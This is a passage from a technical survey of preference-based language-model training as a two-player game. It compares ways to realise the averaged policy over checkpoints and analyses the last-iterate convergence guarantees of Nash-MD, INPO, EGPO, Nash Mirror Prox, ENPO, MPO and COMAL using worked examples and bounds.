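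The simplest exact method is to draw a stored checkpoint at random for each prompt and use it to generate the whole response. The draw has to be repeated even when the same prompt recurs. If a developer permanently assigned each prompt to one checkpoint, a rival that learned the assignment could prepare the best reply to that checkpoint. In the 16-round run from the previous section, exploitability would rise from 0.018 to 0.095.

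The average can be used by drawing one checkpoint for each answer, which runs only one model. Wang and colleagues object that using the average means running several models jointly, but that applies to mixing token probabilities. Drawing checkpoints requires storing all of them, which is practical for three but not for the hundreds of thousands in the worst-case bound.

Keeping only a random sample of the checkpoints has limited benefit. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,000 randomly chosen checkpoints are enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, that none of 1,000 rivals fixed in advance has a win rate against the sample more than five percentage points above its win rate against the full mixture. Extending this guarantee to every possible 100-token response by the same argument requires about 217,000 checkpoints, roughly as many as the training bound.

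Storage is a smaller problem when policies are small. *COvolve* (2026) uses policies written as programs, which are much easier to store than large networks. A language model writes the policies, while a second designer creates environments to defeat them. The method keeps all past policies, computes the mixture with the best worst-case return over all stored environments, and samples each policy with probability equal to its weight in that mixture.

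### Mixing the next-token probabilities

The mixture can also generate text one token at a time, as an ordinary language model does. Suppose checkpoint i has weight wᵢ in the mixture. Write πᵢ(h) for the probability that it begins a response with the text h, and πᵢ(v | h) for the probability that its next token is v. The mixture begins with h with probability

m(h) = sum over i of wᵢ πᵢ(h).

The probability of the next token is the probability of the longer text divided by that of the shorter one:

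m(v | h) = m(hv) / m(h) = sum over i of wᵢ(h) πᵢ(v | h),

where wᵢ(h) = wᵢ πᵢ(h) / m(h).

By Bayes' rule, the new weight wᵢ(h) is the probability that checkpoint i was drawn, given the text so far. After each token, we multiply each checkpoint's weight by the probability that checkpoint gave the token, then rescale the weights to sum to one. When we multiply the next-token probabilities for a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel and leave m(y), so this method gives exactly the same distribution over responses as drawing one checkpoint and sampling the whole response from it.

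Running every checkpoint on every token takes much more compute than drawing one checkpoint at random, and it has no advantage for answering users. But unlike a random draw, it gives the mixture's actual probabilities, which are useful for training and testing a replacement.

Most systems that combine language models leave out the update. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes the conventional method as averaging the models' next-token predictions with weights that stay the same throughout the response. This is equivalent to drawing a new checkpoint for every token.

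The difference matters when later words depend on earlier ones. Suppose one checkpoint always writes "yes, R1" and another always writes "no, R2", where R1 is a reason for yes and R2 a reason for no. The exact mixture writes each response half the time, because once the text begins with "yes", the second checkpoint's weight falls to zero. If the weights instead stay fixed at one half, and each checkpoint gives its own reason whatever the first word is, the system writes "yes, R1", "yes, R2", "no, R1" and "no, R2" equally often, so half of its outputs are combinations that neither checkpoint would write.

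Suppose the judge is indifferent between the two coherent answers but prefers either to an incoherent one 90% of the time. A rival that always writes "yes, R1" then wins half the time against the exact mixture. Against the fixed-weight system, it wins half the time when the system's output is coherent and 90% of the time when it isn't, or 70% overall. If a response has ten later points at which the checkpoints disagree in this way, only about one output in a thousand follows a single checkpoint throughout.

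Real checkpoints would usually do better than this, because a good language model tends to follow "yes" with a reason for yes. But even coherent continuations can appear in the wrong proportions. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) draws the same distinction between token-level averaging and sequence-level averaging, which differ in that only the second accounts for how likely each checkpoint was to produce the preceding text. The guarantee for the averaged policy requires sequence-level averaging.

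A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. It favours responses to which every checkpoint gives a fairly high probability, and it excludes any response to which even one gives zero probability. For the three deterministic policies in the A, B and C example, it excludes every response. Munos and colleagues, whose Nash-MD method uses a geometric mixture as a training opponent, note that we can't sample from it by drawing a policy and then a response. They mix the logarithms token by token, which gives a different distribution from a geometric mixture of whole responses, and they leave the analysis of the difference to future work.

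### Averaging the parameters

Averaging the checkpoints' parameters produces a single model that needs no extra compute to answer. But its policy need not resemble the average of the checkpoints' policies. In the toy model, the checkpoints for A, B and C have θ = −1, 0 and 1. Their average is θ = 0, which almost always answers B. The mixture of the three checkpoints has zero exploitability, while the model with averaged parameters has an exploitability of 0.2, the highest possible in this game.

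The scores in the toy model are linear in θ, so averaging the parameters averages the scores and gives the geometric mixture of the three policies. B has the highest probability in this mixture because its average score is the highest, even though it had the highest probability in only one checkpoint.

Parameter averaging works much better when the checkpoints are close together. For example, the policies (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.167, 0.367, 0.467) have exploitabilities of 0.04 and 0.06, and their exact mixture is uniform. If the parameters are the scores of the three responses, averaging them gives about (0.312, 0.358, 0.330), with an exploitability of 0.006. For smooth models in general, the gap between the mixture and the parameter average shrinks with the square of the distance between checkpoints, while the exploitability that averaging is meant to cancel shrinks only in proportion to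 the distance. Averaging can therefore remove most of the exploitability caused by a small cycle but may fail completely on a large one. Long responses make this harder, because small differences at each token can add up to a large difference over the whole text.

The average must also cover the whole cycle. If a policy takes 5,000 steps to move from A through C and B and back to A, an average over the last 500 steps is only a slightly older version of the current policy.

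#### Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues tested parameter averaging on a language model. Their Nash-EMA method trains the current model against an opponent whose parameters are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the current model's past parameters. At each step, the new average is β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current parameters. The method is inspired by fictitious play, a classical method in which a player repeatedly finds the best reply to the mixture of all past strategies.

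The formula in the appendix has the starting parameters where the previous average should be, presumably by mistake. Read literally, it would make the average at β = 0.999 almost identical to the starting model, but in the experiments the averaged model beats the starting model 97.7% of the time. Under the usual definition, most of the weight falls on roughly the last 1,000 of the 10,000 steps at β = 0.999 and the last 2,000 at β = 0.9995.

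The "average policy" in the results table is thus one network with averaged parameters, not a randomly drawn checkpoint. The average covers mainly the end of training, and the training opponent was this average rather than the current model. The theorem about the averaged policy therefore doesn't apply to this network. Munos and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the network matches the mixture of past policies, though they cite earlier work in deep learning as a reason to expect a reasonable first-order approximation.

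The models summarized Reddit posts. A larger language model, PaLM 2, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match, which gives a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points. The last two columns of the table show the highest win rate any other trained model achieved against each version.

| β | Average beats last iterate | Best tested rival against last iterate | Best tested rival against average |
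|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 48.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 0.9995 | 65.9% | 73.0% | 55.3% |

Averaging made no clear difference at β = 0.999, but at β = 0.9995 the average easily beat the last iterate and was much harder for the other models to beat. The same Nash-MD model was the strongest rival in all four cases. The results were similar under the smaller preference model that guided training, once the penalty for leaving the reference policy was included, and the averages scored 44.8% and 62.7%.

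Part of the large gain at β = 0.9995 comes from a poor last iterate, which lost to the last iterate of the other run 61.9% of the time. The longer average may have smoothed out a cycle, or only noise from training. Telling these apart would require comparing the averaged network with a random draw among the saved checkpoints, which the experiment didn't include. Each setting also had only one reported model.

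Munos and colleagues conclude that RLHF and the better Nash-MD models outperform all the Nash-EMA models, and suggest that averaged parameters may approximate the mixture poorly here. But in their table, the Nash-EMA model with β = 0.9995 won 51.0% of its matches against RLHF and 50.3% against Nash-MD with equal mixing, both within the margin of error of a tie.

#### Evidence from other games

In small games, researchers can compute a policy's exploitability exactly instead of testing it against a few rivals. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) trained networks by self-play on nine games, all variants of rock, paper, scissors or of two simple card games. A penalty pulled each policy towards a moving average of its own parameters. Over 24 runs per game, the averaged network was significantly less exploitable than the last iterate in four of the nine games and significantly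 more exploitable in none.

The size of the gain varied. Exploitability fell from 0.280 to 0.105 in a version of the card game Goofspiel with many useless moves, but only from 0.314 to 0.249 in a biased version of rock, paper, scissors, where the averaged network was still far from equilibrium. These figures are in each game's own payoffs and don't translate into win rates. In ordinary Kuhn poker, exploitability was 0.013 with or without averaging. Maidment and colleagues' plot of one of the rock, paper, scissors variants shows the policy circling near the equilibrium in small loops, which is where parameter averaging should work best.

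A larger test comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players can't see most of the map. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, compared averaged parameters with the last iterate every 1,000 training iterations in three large runs. The averaged parameters were weaker at first, because at iteration 1,000 the random starting parameters still made up a third of the average. From iteration 4,000 on, they were stronger at every comparison, by a mean of 65 Elo points, or a win rate of about 59%. By iteration 39,000 the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or a win rate of about 55%.

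Straka and colleagues deployed the averaged network, which later beat the two strongest human players. They suspect that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and preserves skill against opponents that the current model no longer meets in self-play, but they don't determine which effect matters. The averaged network could also beat the last iterate and still be highly exploitable.

Together these results make parameter averaging a cheap thing to try. They do not justify quoting the averaged policy's bound for the averaged network.

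### Distilling the mixture into one model

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the mixture. The developer repeatedly picks a prompt, draws a checkpoint at random, and records its response. The student is then trained on the recorded responses. Each response is an exact sample from the mixture and takes only one checkpoint to produce. After training, the developer can delete the checkpoints.

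The student learns which parts of a response belong together by training on whole responses. In the earlier example, every recorded response that starts with "yes" continues with R1, so the student isn't trained to produce "yes, R2". Some older methods train on averaged token predictions instead. *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) describes such schemes for models that correct sentences. If the average uses fixed weights, the student also learns to imitate its incoherent combinations. Using the updated weights derived above would avoid this.

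The student's loss of win rate has a simple bound. Let m be the mixture and s the student, and define their total variation distance as

TV(s, m) = ½ × sum over y of |s(y) − m(y)|.

This is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one policy into the other. A rival gains most if every response that lost probability was one it never beat and every response that gained probability is one it always beats. Its win rate then rises by exactly TV(s, m), so for any rival

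exploitability of s ≤ exploitability of m + TV(s, m).

With many prompts, the last term becomes the average distance over prompts. The bound holds for any replacement for the mixture, however it was obtained. In the "yes" and "no" example, the fixed-weight system is a distance of 0.5 from the exact mixture, and its exploitability is 0.2 higher.

Training on samples minimizes the divergence KL(m ‖ s) rather than this distance, but by Pinsker's inequality the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence. To guarantee that distillation adds no more than 0.05 to exploitability, the divergence must be at most 0.005 for the whole response. The divergence of a response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so over 100 tokens it can average only 0.00005 per token. A student that misses this very strict requirement may still be fine, because many differences, such as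 a choice between two equally good phrasings, don't affect the judge.

A developer can at least measure how close the student is to the mixture. Running all the checkpoints over a complete response sampled from the mixture gives that response's exact probability under the mixture, m(y). The average of log m(y) − log s(y) over many such responses, where s(y) is the probability under the student, estimates the divergence.

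The student is still limited by its architecture. If we distil the uniform mixture of A, B and C into the one-parameter toy model, the best fit is θ = 0, the same model that almost always answers B. We would detect this failure by measuring the divergence, which is about 5.6, over a thousand times the limit of 0.005. A model with a separate score for each response could copy the mixture exactly.

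## Last-round guarantees for the regularized game

If the last-round policy is close to an equilibrium, there is no need to merge or distil checkpoints. Plain self-play doesn't ensure this. With the KL penalty in the payoffs, the last iterate of a suitable algorithm does converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

### One equilibrium for each penalty

Munos and colleagues define the payoff of the regularized game as

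P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ μ) + τ KL(π′ ‖ μ),

where μ is the reference policy and τ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. Each player pays for its own distance from μ, and one player's cost is the other's gain. A policy that plays a copy of itself still scores one half. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those μ writes, and μ may be known to be safe.

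The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, although the original game can have many. Suppose p and q were two different equilibria of the regularized game. No policy scores more than one half against q, and both p and q score at least one half against q, so both are best replies to q. Now take an even mixture of p and q. Its win rate against q is the average of theirs, but its KL penalty is smaller than the average of theirs because KL divergence is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score more than one half against q, which is impossible.

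The best reply to a fixed opponent multiplies each response's probability under μ by the exponential of its win rate divided by τ. The regularized equilibrium π*_τ is the best reply to itself, so

π*_τ(y) = μ(y) exp( P(y ≻ π*_τ) / τ ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability can differ from its probability under μ by more than a factor of e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

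The table shows this equation solved for the cycle of A, B and C from the earlier sections, with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the reference policy.

| τ | Regularized equilibrium (A, B, C) | Best rival's win rate in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| reference policy itself | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 54.0% |
| 1 | (0.508, 0.283, 0.209) | 54.5% |
| 0.1 | (0.447, 0.239, 0.314) | 54.1% |
| 0.01 | (0.341, 0.318, 0.341) | 50.5% |

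At τ = 0.1, perfect training would produce a policy slightly more exploitable than the starting policy. Only the weakest penalty brings the policy near the uniform mixture.

### How Nash-MD converges

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, performs two operations in each round. It first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

ν_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ),

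where η is the step size and "∝" means "proportional to". It then applies a multiplicative-weights update to the mixture, using win rates against that same mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ ν_t(y) × exp( η P(y ≻ ν_t) ).

The algorithm needs only the current and reference policies, so a developer doesn't have to store earlier checkpoints.

Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues bounds the change in each round:

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η².

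The proof bounds how each of the two operations changes the divergence from the equilibrium. Mixing in μ removes a fraction ητ of the divergence, but it may add up to ητ [KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) − KL(ν_t ‖ μ)]. The update then adds at most η [1/2 − P(π*_τ ≻ ν_t)] + 2η². Apart from 2η², the two additions sum to η [1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ ≻ ν_t)], because the update both starts from ν_t and plays against it. This sum can't be positive, since the regularized equilibrium scores at least one half against every policy in the regularized game.

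In plain self-play on the cycle, each update pushed the policy outwards and nothing pulled it back. Here the penalty supplies a pull proportional to the remaining divergence. With a fixed step size, the bound on the divergence levels off at 2η/τ, where the pull and the push balance. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step over time, with η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), and obtain

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

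We can reduce the constant 8 to 1/2 with the same induction by using Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the bound for self-play, to replace 2η² with η²/8.

### Converting the guarantee into win rates

The regularized equilibrium scores at least one half against any rival π′ when the score includes the penalties. Moving the penalties to the other side gives a statement about the judge's actual preferences:

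P(π*_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ).

The regularized equilibrium therefore wins at least half the time against any policy no farther from μ than itself. Against policies farther from μ, the guaranteed win rate falls by τ for each extra unit of divergence.

The bound is often pessimistic. Adding τ KL(π′ ‖ π*_τ) to the right-hand side turns it into an equality, so the bound is loose when the rival is also far from the equilibrium. In the cycle at τ = 0.1, it guarantees a win rate of 34% against a rival that always answers C, while the true win rate is 46%.

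For the last iterate, we also have to subtract the training error, which Pinsker's inequality bounds as it did for a distilled model:

P(π_T ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ) − √( KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) / 2 ).

By Theorem 1, the last term is at most 2/(τ√(T + 1)). This bound falls to 0.05 after about 160,000 rounds at τ = 0.1 and about 16 million at τ = 0.01. The sharper constant reduces these numbers to 10,000 and 1 million. A weaker penalty thus gives a better guarantee in the original game, but Nash-MD needs many more rounds to reach it.

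The next table shows the win rate that the bound guarantees when we leave out the training error and the helpful term τ KL(π*_τ ‖ μ), which depends on the game.

| Rival | Divergence from μ | Guarantee at τ = 0.1 | Guarantee at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference policy | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Best of 16 samples from μ | at most 2.8 | 22% | 47% |
| One response with probability e^(−5) under μ | 5 | 0% | 45% |
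| One response with probability e^(−50) under μ | 50 | none | 0% |

A 100-token response has a probability of only e^(−50) under μ even if μ gives each token a probability of about 61%. At τ = 0.01, the penalty for a rival with this probability cancels the entire one half. The bound is then vacuous unless the regularized equilibrium is far enough from μ to outweigh the training error.

The regularized equilibrium can actually have this weakness, so it isn't only a defect of the proof. Suppose a response G beats every other response with certainty, and all the others tie with each other. The original equilibrium always gives G. At τ = 0.01, the regularized equilibrium gives G almost every time if μ(G) is e^(−40). If μ(G) is e^(−50), it gives G only half the time, and a rival that always gives G wins 75% of the time. If μ(G) is e^(−60), it gives G about once in 22,000 attempts, and the rival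 wins nearly every match.

The guarantee is therefore useful against policies whose answers resemble μ's, such as the reference model itself or a version of it that picks the best of a few samples. It is weak against a stronger model whose answers μ would almost never produce. Updating the reference policy during training can remove this bias, but training for more rounds with a fixed μ can't.

### Later methods with different rates

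Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, analyse INPO, which also updates a geometric mixture of π_t and μ but measures win rates against π_t. They prove that the divergence of the last iterate is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is the larger of 1 and Bτ, and B is an assumed limit on how far any response's log-probability moves from its value under μ.

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, object that nobody has verified this assumption. A short calculation verifies it for exact updates that start from μ. Let the spread be the difference between the largest and smallest values of log(π_t(y)/μ(y)). The spread starts at zero, and each INPO update multiplies it by 1 − ητ and then adds at most η, so it never exceeds 1/τ. Hence B is at most 1/τ and C is 1. The objection still applies to a trained network, which may not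 follow the exact updates.

Online IPO adapts IPO (identity preference optimization), which fits a model to a fixed set of comparisons by training the log-probability ratio of the preferred response to the other one, relative to μ, towards 1/(2τ). Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both responses from the current model instead. They prove that the resulting loss is stationary only at the regularized equilibrium and that its expected gradient is the same as that of self-play in the regularized game. These results identify where training can stop, but they don't give a convergence rate. They also don't carry over to the online version of DPO (direct preference optimization), a popular method based on the Bradley–Terry model. With two responses and any preference other than an even split, the equilibrium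 is not a stationary point of the online DPO loss.

EGPO converges faster by looking one step ahead. In each round, it first computes a trial policy from the win rates against π_t, then returns to π_t and makes the real update using win rates against the trial policy. This counters the tendency to chase an opponent around a cycle. Near the uniform equilibrium of the A, B and C game, with no penalty and η = 5, a plain update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 15% per round, while a look-ahead update reduces it by about 12%. Adding the penalty also pulls the policy toward equilibrium.

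With exact win rates, Zhou and colleagues prove that the divergence shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ in every round. Optimization researchers call this a linear rate because the error follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But the theorem requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2Y + 1), where Y is the number of possible responses. There are 50,000^100 possible texts of 100 tokens, which makes the permitted step size so small that the guarantee is of no practical use.

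Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, remove this dependence. Their method, Nash Mirror Prox, also computes a trial policy and then updates against it. If τ is at most 1/2 and training starts from μ, they prove that

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 + 2τ)^(−T) / (2τ),

whatever the number of responses. Written in logarithms of probabilities, the exact updates of Nash Mirror Prox and EGPO are identical once we match their step sizes. The bound above corresponds to an EGPO step size of 2/(1 + 2τ), or about 1.67 at τ = 0.1. The tiny steps are therefore a limitation of the EGPO proof and not of the algorithm.

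The following table gives the number of exact rounds after which each theorem guarantees a training error of at most 0.05 in the win rate. The EGPO numbers use the bound KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) ≤ 1/(2τ).

| Method | Rounds at τ = 0.1 | Rounds at τ = 0.01 | Win-rate evaluations per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | 160,000 | 16 million | 1 |
| INPO, with C = 1 | 640,000 | 64 million | 1 |
| EGPO, 3 responses | 487 | about 6,500 | 2 |
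| EGPO, 50,000^100 responses | about 10^472 | more than 10^472 | 2 |
| Nash Mirror Prox | 38 | 466 | 2 |
| Online IPO | no rate | no rate | – |

These are upper bounds, so they don't show which algorithm is actually fastest. A newer proof can also change a method's place in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues list ONPO, a method based on optimistic mirror descent, as having no last-iterate guarantee, but *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* reports a linear rate for ONPO's last iterate in its published abstract.

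Convergence also depends on the structure of the preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a last-iterate guarantee for mirror descent, the family of updates that includes Nash-MD and INPO. The rate depends on how far the payoffs are from additive, meaning that each response contributes separately. When the payoffs are close enough to additive, even jumping to the best reply in every round converges at a geometric rate. The cycle of A, B and C shows why a condition is necessary. With a uniform reference policy, jumping to the best reply converges near the equilibrium only if τ is above about 0.115. Below that value, the policy spirals outwards.

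### What happens when updates are inexact

Each "evaluation" in the table returns the exact win rate of every possible response against a policy, which no judge can supply for text. INPO avoids computing these win rates. It samples pairs from the current model, asks the judge which response is better, and fits the model to the answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the exact update is the only minimizer of the loss. Their convergence theorem assumes that exact update in every round and does not bound the error from finite data or imperfect optimization.

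Zhou and colleagues do allow for sampling error. If each estimated win rate has independent noise with variance parameter σ², the expected divergence no longer tends to zero, but its bound levels off at

4σ² log(3Y) / τ.

For three responses and τ = 0.1, a training error of 0.05 requires σ² to be at most about 0.000057. Estimating a win rate that accurately takes about 4,400 comparisons for each response, twice per round. With 50,000^100 responses, it takes about 2.2 million comparisons per response, and the theorem still requires tiny steps.

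EGPO also has a form that takes ordinary gradient steps on an IPO loss, which avoids solving a separate optimization problem in each round. The two forms are equivalent when every response has its own parameter and the training pairs come uniformly from all possible responses. For a language model, most responses drawn this way would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues use a different sampling method that their theorem doesn't cover. They sample from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and restrict each choice to the ten likeliest tokens.

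A separate theorem covers optimization error in Nash Mirror Prox. Suppose the log-probabilities in each step's solution are within ε̄ of the exact values for every response, up to a shared constant. The final policy then falls short by at most 4√ε̄/τ in the regularized game. A shortfall of 0.05 at τ = 0.1 requires ε̄ to be about 0.0000016. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that gradient descent on sampled comparisons can reach this accuracy with one parameter per response, but the batch size grows as 1/ε̄². For this ε̄, that is about 400 billion samples per gradient step, before the theorem's other factors.

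The accuracy requirement applies even to responses that training never samples. For language models, Tiapkin and colleagues take only one or a few gradient steps at a time and keep the update near a moving average of the parameters instead of near π_t. Their guarantees therefore support the design of the practical method but do not bound the exploitability of the network it produces.

### Measuring the last iterate in small games

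Zhou and colleagues tested several algorithms on small games, using exact updates and a separate parameter for each response, and plotted the regularized game's duality gap after each update. EGPO's gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected from the theorem, until it reached the plot's lower limit of one millionth. EGPO was among the fastest methods throughout, and its advantage was largest at τ = 0.01, the weakest penalty shown.

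At larger values of τ, plain online mirror descent did about as well. Nash-MD plateaued, as its bound allows with a fixed step size. All methods used the same step size for a given τ, so the test doesn't show how each would do with its own best setting. Because the gap includes the penalties, a value near zero means that the last iterate is close to the regularized equilibrium, but another policy may still beat it in the original game.

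Tiapkin and colleagues used a harder test, in which a neural network chose among a fixed set of actions for randomly generated contexts, and the preferences didn't fit a Bradley–Terry model. They measured the network's shortfall against its best rival during training and averaged it over ten runs. After 500 steps, Nash Mirror Prox was no better than online IPO. From about 1,000 steps it outperformed all the other methods, and its relative lead kept growing in runs of up to 50,000 steps.

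The shortfalls in this experiment are much larger than the millionths in the exact test; the plots on a conference poster by Tiapkin and colleagues have axes marked at 0.1 and 0.01. EGPO has the same exact update as Nash Mirror Prox but was not stable enough to match it here. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to the network, because two gradient steps approximate the ideal update poorly, while a slowly moving target spreads the update over many steps. The best version of their method also slowed the target further as training went on. The result suggests that how a method approximates its updates can matter more than its proven convergence rate.

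### When training never samples the best response

The exact algorithms can raise the probability of a response from e^(−40) to nearly one because they receive its win rate in every round. An algorithm that learns only from its own samples would have to sample that response first. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, from June 2026, proves that this requirement can make INPO fail for an exponentially long time.

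The proof constructs a game in which INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant in every round, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

where n is the number of samples per round. At τ = 0.1, this excludes nothing of interest. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, INPO can draw 1.8 billion samples and still fail with a probability of at least 90%. The language-model experiments in the same paper use values of τ of 0.0025 or less, for which the threshold exceeds 10^41 samples. This is a worst case, and a good reference model may already write the important responses often enough. But it shows that the 1/T rate for exact INPO can't hold in general for the sampled version.

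The proposed remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO), adds a second policy whose job is to find informative responses. In each round, the algorithm

1. collects pairs with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer, and estimates how often each response beats the current policy;
2. fits the next policy to these estimates, with an extra term that rewards it for giving high probability to the current policy's own samples, which keeps the update small;
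3. chooses a new explorer that samples where the new policy could still differ most from some alternative, given how tightly the existing data limit that difference.

The total shortfall over T rounds then grows roughly in proportion to √T, with no factor exponential in 1/τ, but this guarantee doesn't apply to the last iterate. ENPO returns either the uniform mixture of all rounds or the round with the smallest duality gap. A developer who wants a single model must therefore find that round, which requires finding the strongest rival to every candidate. The theory also assumes a finite set of policies and a number of comparisons per round that grows as the cube of the round number, so round 100 alone takes about a million comparisons.

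A variant called BENPO reduces the growth of the total shortfall to log T, but it has to solve a complete game in every round. Its bound is also on the sum over the rounds, so the last round could be worse than average.

For language models, the paper replaces the search for an explorer with DENPO, an approximation that takes less computation. At INPO's default step size, DENPO's mean win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark was 50.7%, almost the same as INPO's. With a step size eight times as large and a quarter of the penalty, INPO fell to 17.7%, well below the starting model's 36.4%, while DENPO rose to 55.1%. The difference could come from better exploration or from DENPO's extra term for keeping updates small.

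## Last-round guarantees for the original game

A fixed KL penalty keeps the last iterate away from the original game's equilibrium, but without the penalty, plain self-play can cycle. Researchers have tried three fixes: moving the reference policy during training, predicting how the opponent will change, and training on a running average of the policy. Each has a theorem about the original game, but the theorems rely on assumptions that a language model is unlikely to satisfy.

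### Moving the reference policy

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL both use two loops. The inner loop solves the regularized game for a fixed reference policy. The outer loop makes that solution the new reference policy and restarts the inner loop. Wang and colleagues, who developed MPO, call the reference policy a magnet because it attracts the policy being trained. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as a meta-algorithm because any method that solves the regularized game can serve as the inner loop.

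In the previous section's example, the regularized equilibrium produced the unbeatable response G only about once in 22,000 answers, because G was very rare under the reference policy. If we make that equilibrium the new reference and solve the game again at τ = 0.01, the odds of G grow by another factor of e^50, and the model answers G practically every time.

The next table follows the outer loop on the cycle of A, B and C at τ = 0.1, with exact inner solutions.

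| Outer step | Policy (A, B, C) | KL(π* ‖ π_t) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.500, 0.300, 0.200) | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| 1 | (0.447, 0.239, 0.314) | 0.033 | 0.041 |
| 2 | (0.353, 0.260, 0.386) | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 3 | (0.305, 0.309, 0.386) | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| 5 | (0.317, 0.354, 0.329) | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The policy still circles the uniform mixture, but spirals inwards. Although the first step more than halves the divergence, it slightly raises exploitability, so a developer who stopped there would have a policy that does no better against its best rival than the initial one.

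### Why each outer step gets closer

Let π_t be the reference policy and π_{t+1} the solution of its regularized game. The equation for the regularized equilibrium gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_{t+1}) / τ ) / Z_t.

This is the update of plain self-play with step size 1/τ, except that it uses win rates against the new policy instead of the old one. Take logarithms and average both sides, once over responses from the original equilibrium π* and once over responses from π_{t+1}. Subtracting one result from the other removes Z_t and leaves

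KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) − (1/τ)( P(π* ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2 ).

The middle term on the right is the distance the policy has just moved. The last term is the equilibrium policy's lead over the new policy, which can't be negative. The divergence from π* therefore falls whenever the policy moves, for any τ. Liu and colleagues prove the same decrease as an inequality.

A falling divergence could still level off above zero. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues sum the equation over all outer steps. The total movement is at most KL(π* ‖ π_1), so the steps must shrink to zero, and an outer step must leave unchanged any policy that the sequence approaches. Every response to which such a policy gives positive probability ties with it, but a response with zero probability might still beat it.

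Liu and colleagues close this gap by assuming that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The falling divergence then keeps the trained policy's probabilities for these responses away from zero, and the limit is an equilibrium of the original game, though the theorem gives no convergence rate.

They call the assumption mild, and it is weaker than the bounded log-ratios that earlier proofs assumed, but it is still implausible for a language model. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some probability, so the equilibrium would have to do the same. The assumption fails if even one string of gibberish loses to the equilibrium policy.

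The loop can converge without it. Suppose a Condorcet winner w beats every other response with a probability of at least 1/2 + Δ. Then the equilibrium policy's lead is at least Δ times the probability that the current policy gives to other responses. Since that probability never rises, adding up the equation gives

1 − π_T(w) ≤ τ log(1/π_1(w)) / (ΔT)

after T outer steps. The likeliest case for a language model lies between these two, with an equilibrium that mixes several good answers and leaves out the bad ones. Neither argument covers the last iterate there. The equation does bound the average of the outer policies in every case, since no rival that always answers y beats that average by more than τ log(1/π_1(y))/T.

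Wang and colleagues don't state a full-support assumption, but their proof needs something like it. They argue that each outer step reduces the divergence by at least some fixed amount until it reaches zero, and they take that amount over a set that includes policies giving some responses zero probability. If A and B tie and the reference policy never gives C, an outer step leaves the reference unchanged even when C beats the reference, so the reduction is zero and the argument fails.

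### Linear inside, asymptotic outside

MPO's abstract reports both a linear rate and convergence to the original equilibrium, but these results come from separate theorems. The linear rate applies to the inner loop, where the divergence from the current regularized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + ητ per round if the step size η is small enough. The theorem about the original game shows only that the regularized equilibria converge as the number of outer steps tends to infinity. A further theorem covers updating the reference at fixed intervals, but in its proof the interval also tends to infinity.

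An appendix shows that, in the original game, the duality gap after N outer steps is at most a constant times 1/√N, where the constant depends on the game. But the proof uses squared differences in probability instead of KL divergence to measure distance between policies, so it applies to a different algorithm from the one Wang and colleagues run.

A larger τ makes the inner game easier to solve but shortens the outer steps, so more of them are needed. For the inner loop, Liu and colleagues prove that penalized mirror descent multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ητ/2 per round, provided η is at most τ/(τ² + 1/2). The table combines this bound with the number of outer steps the A, B and C example needs to get the divergence below 0.0001. At that level, no rival wins more than 50.7% of the time.

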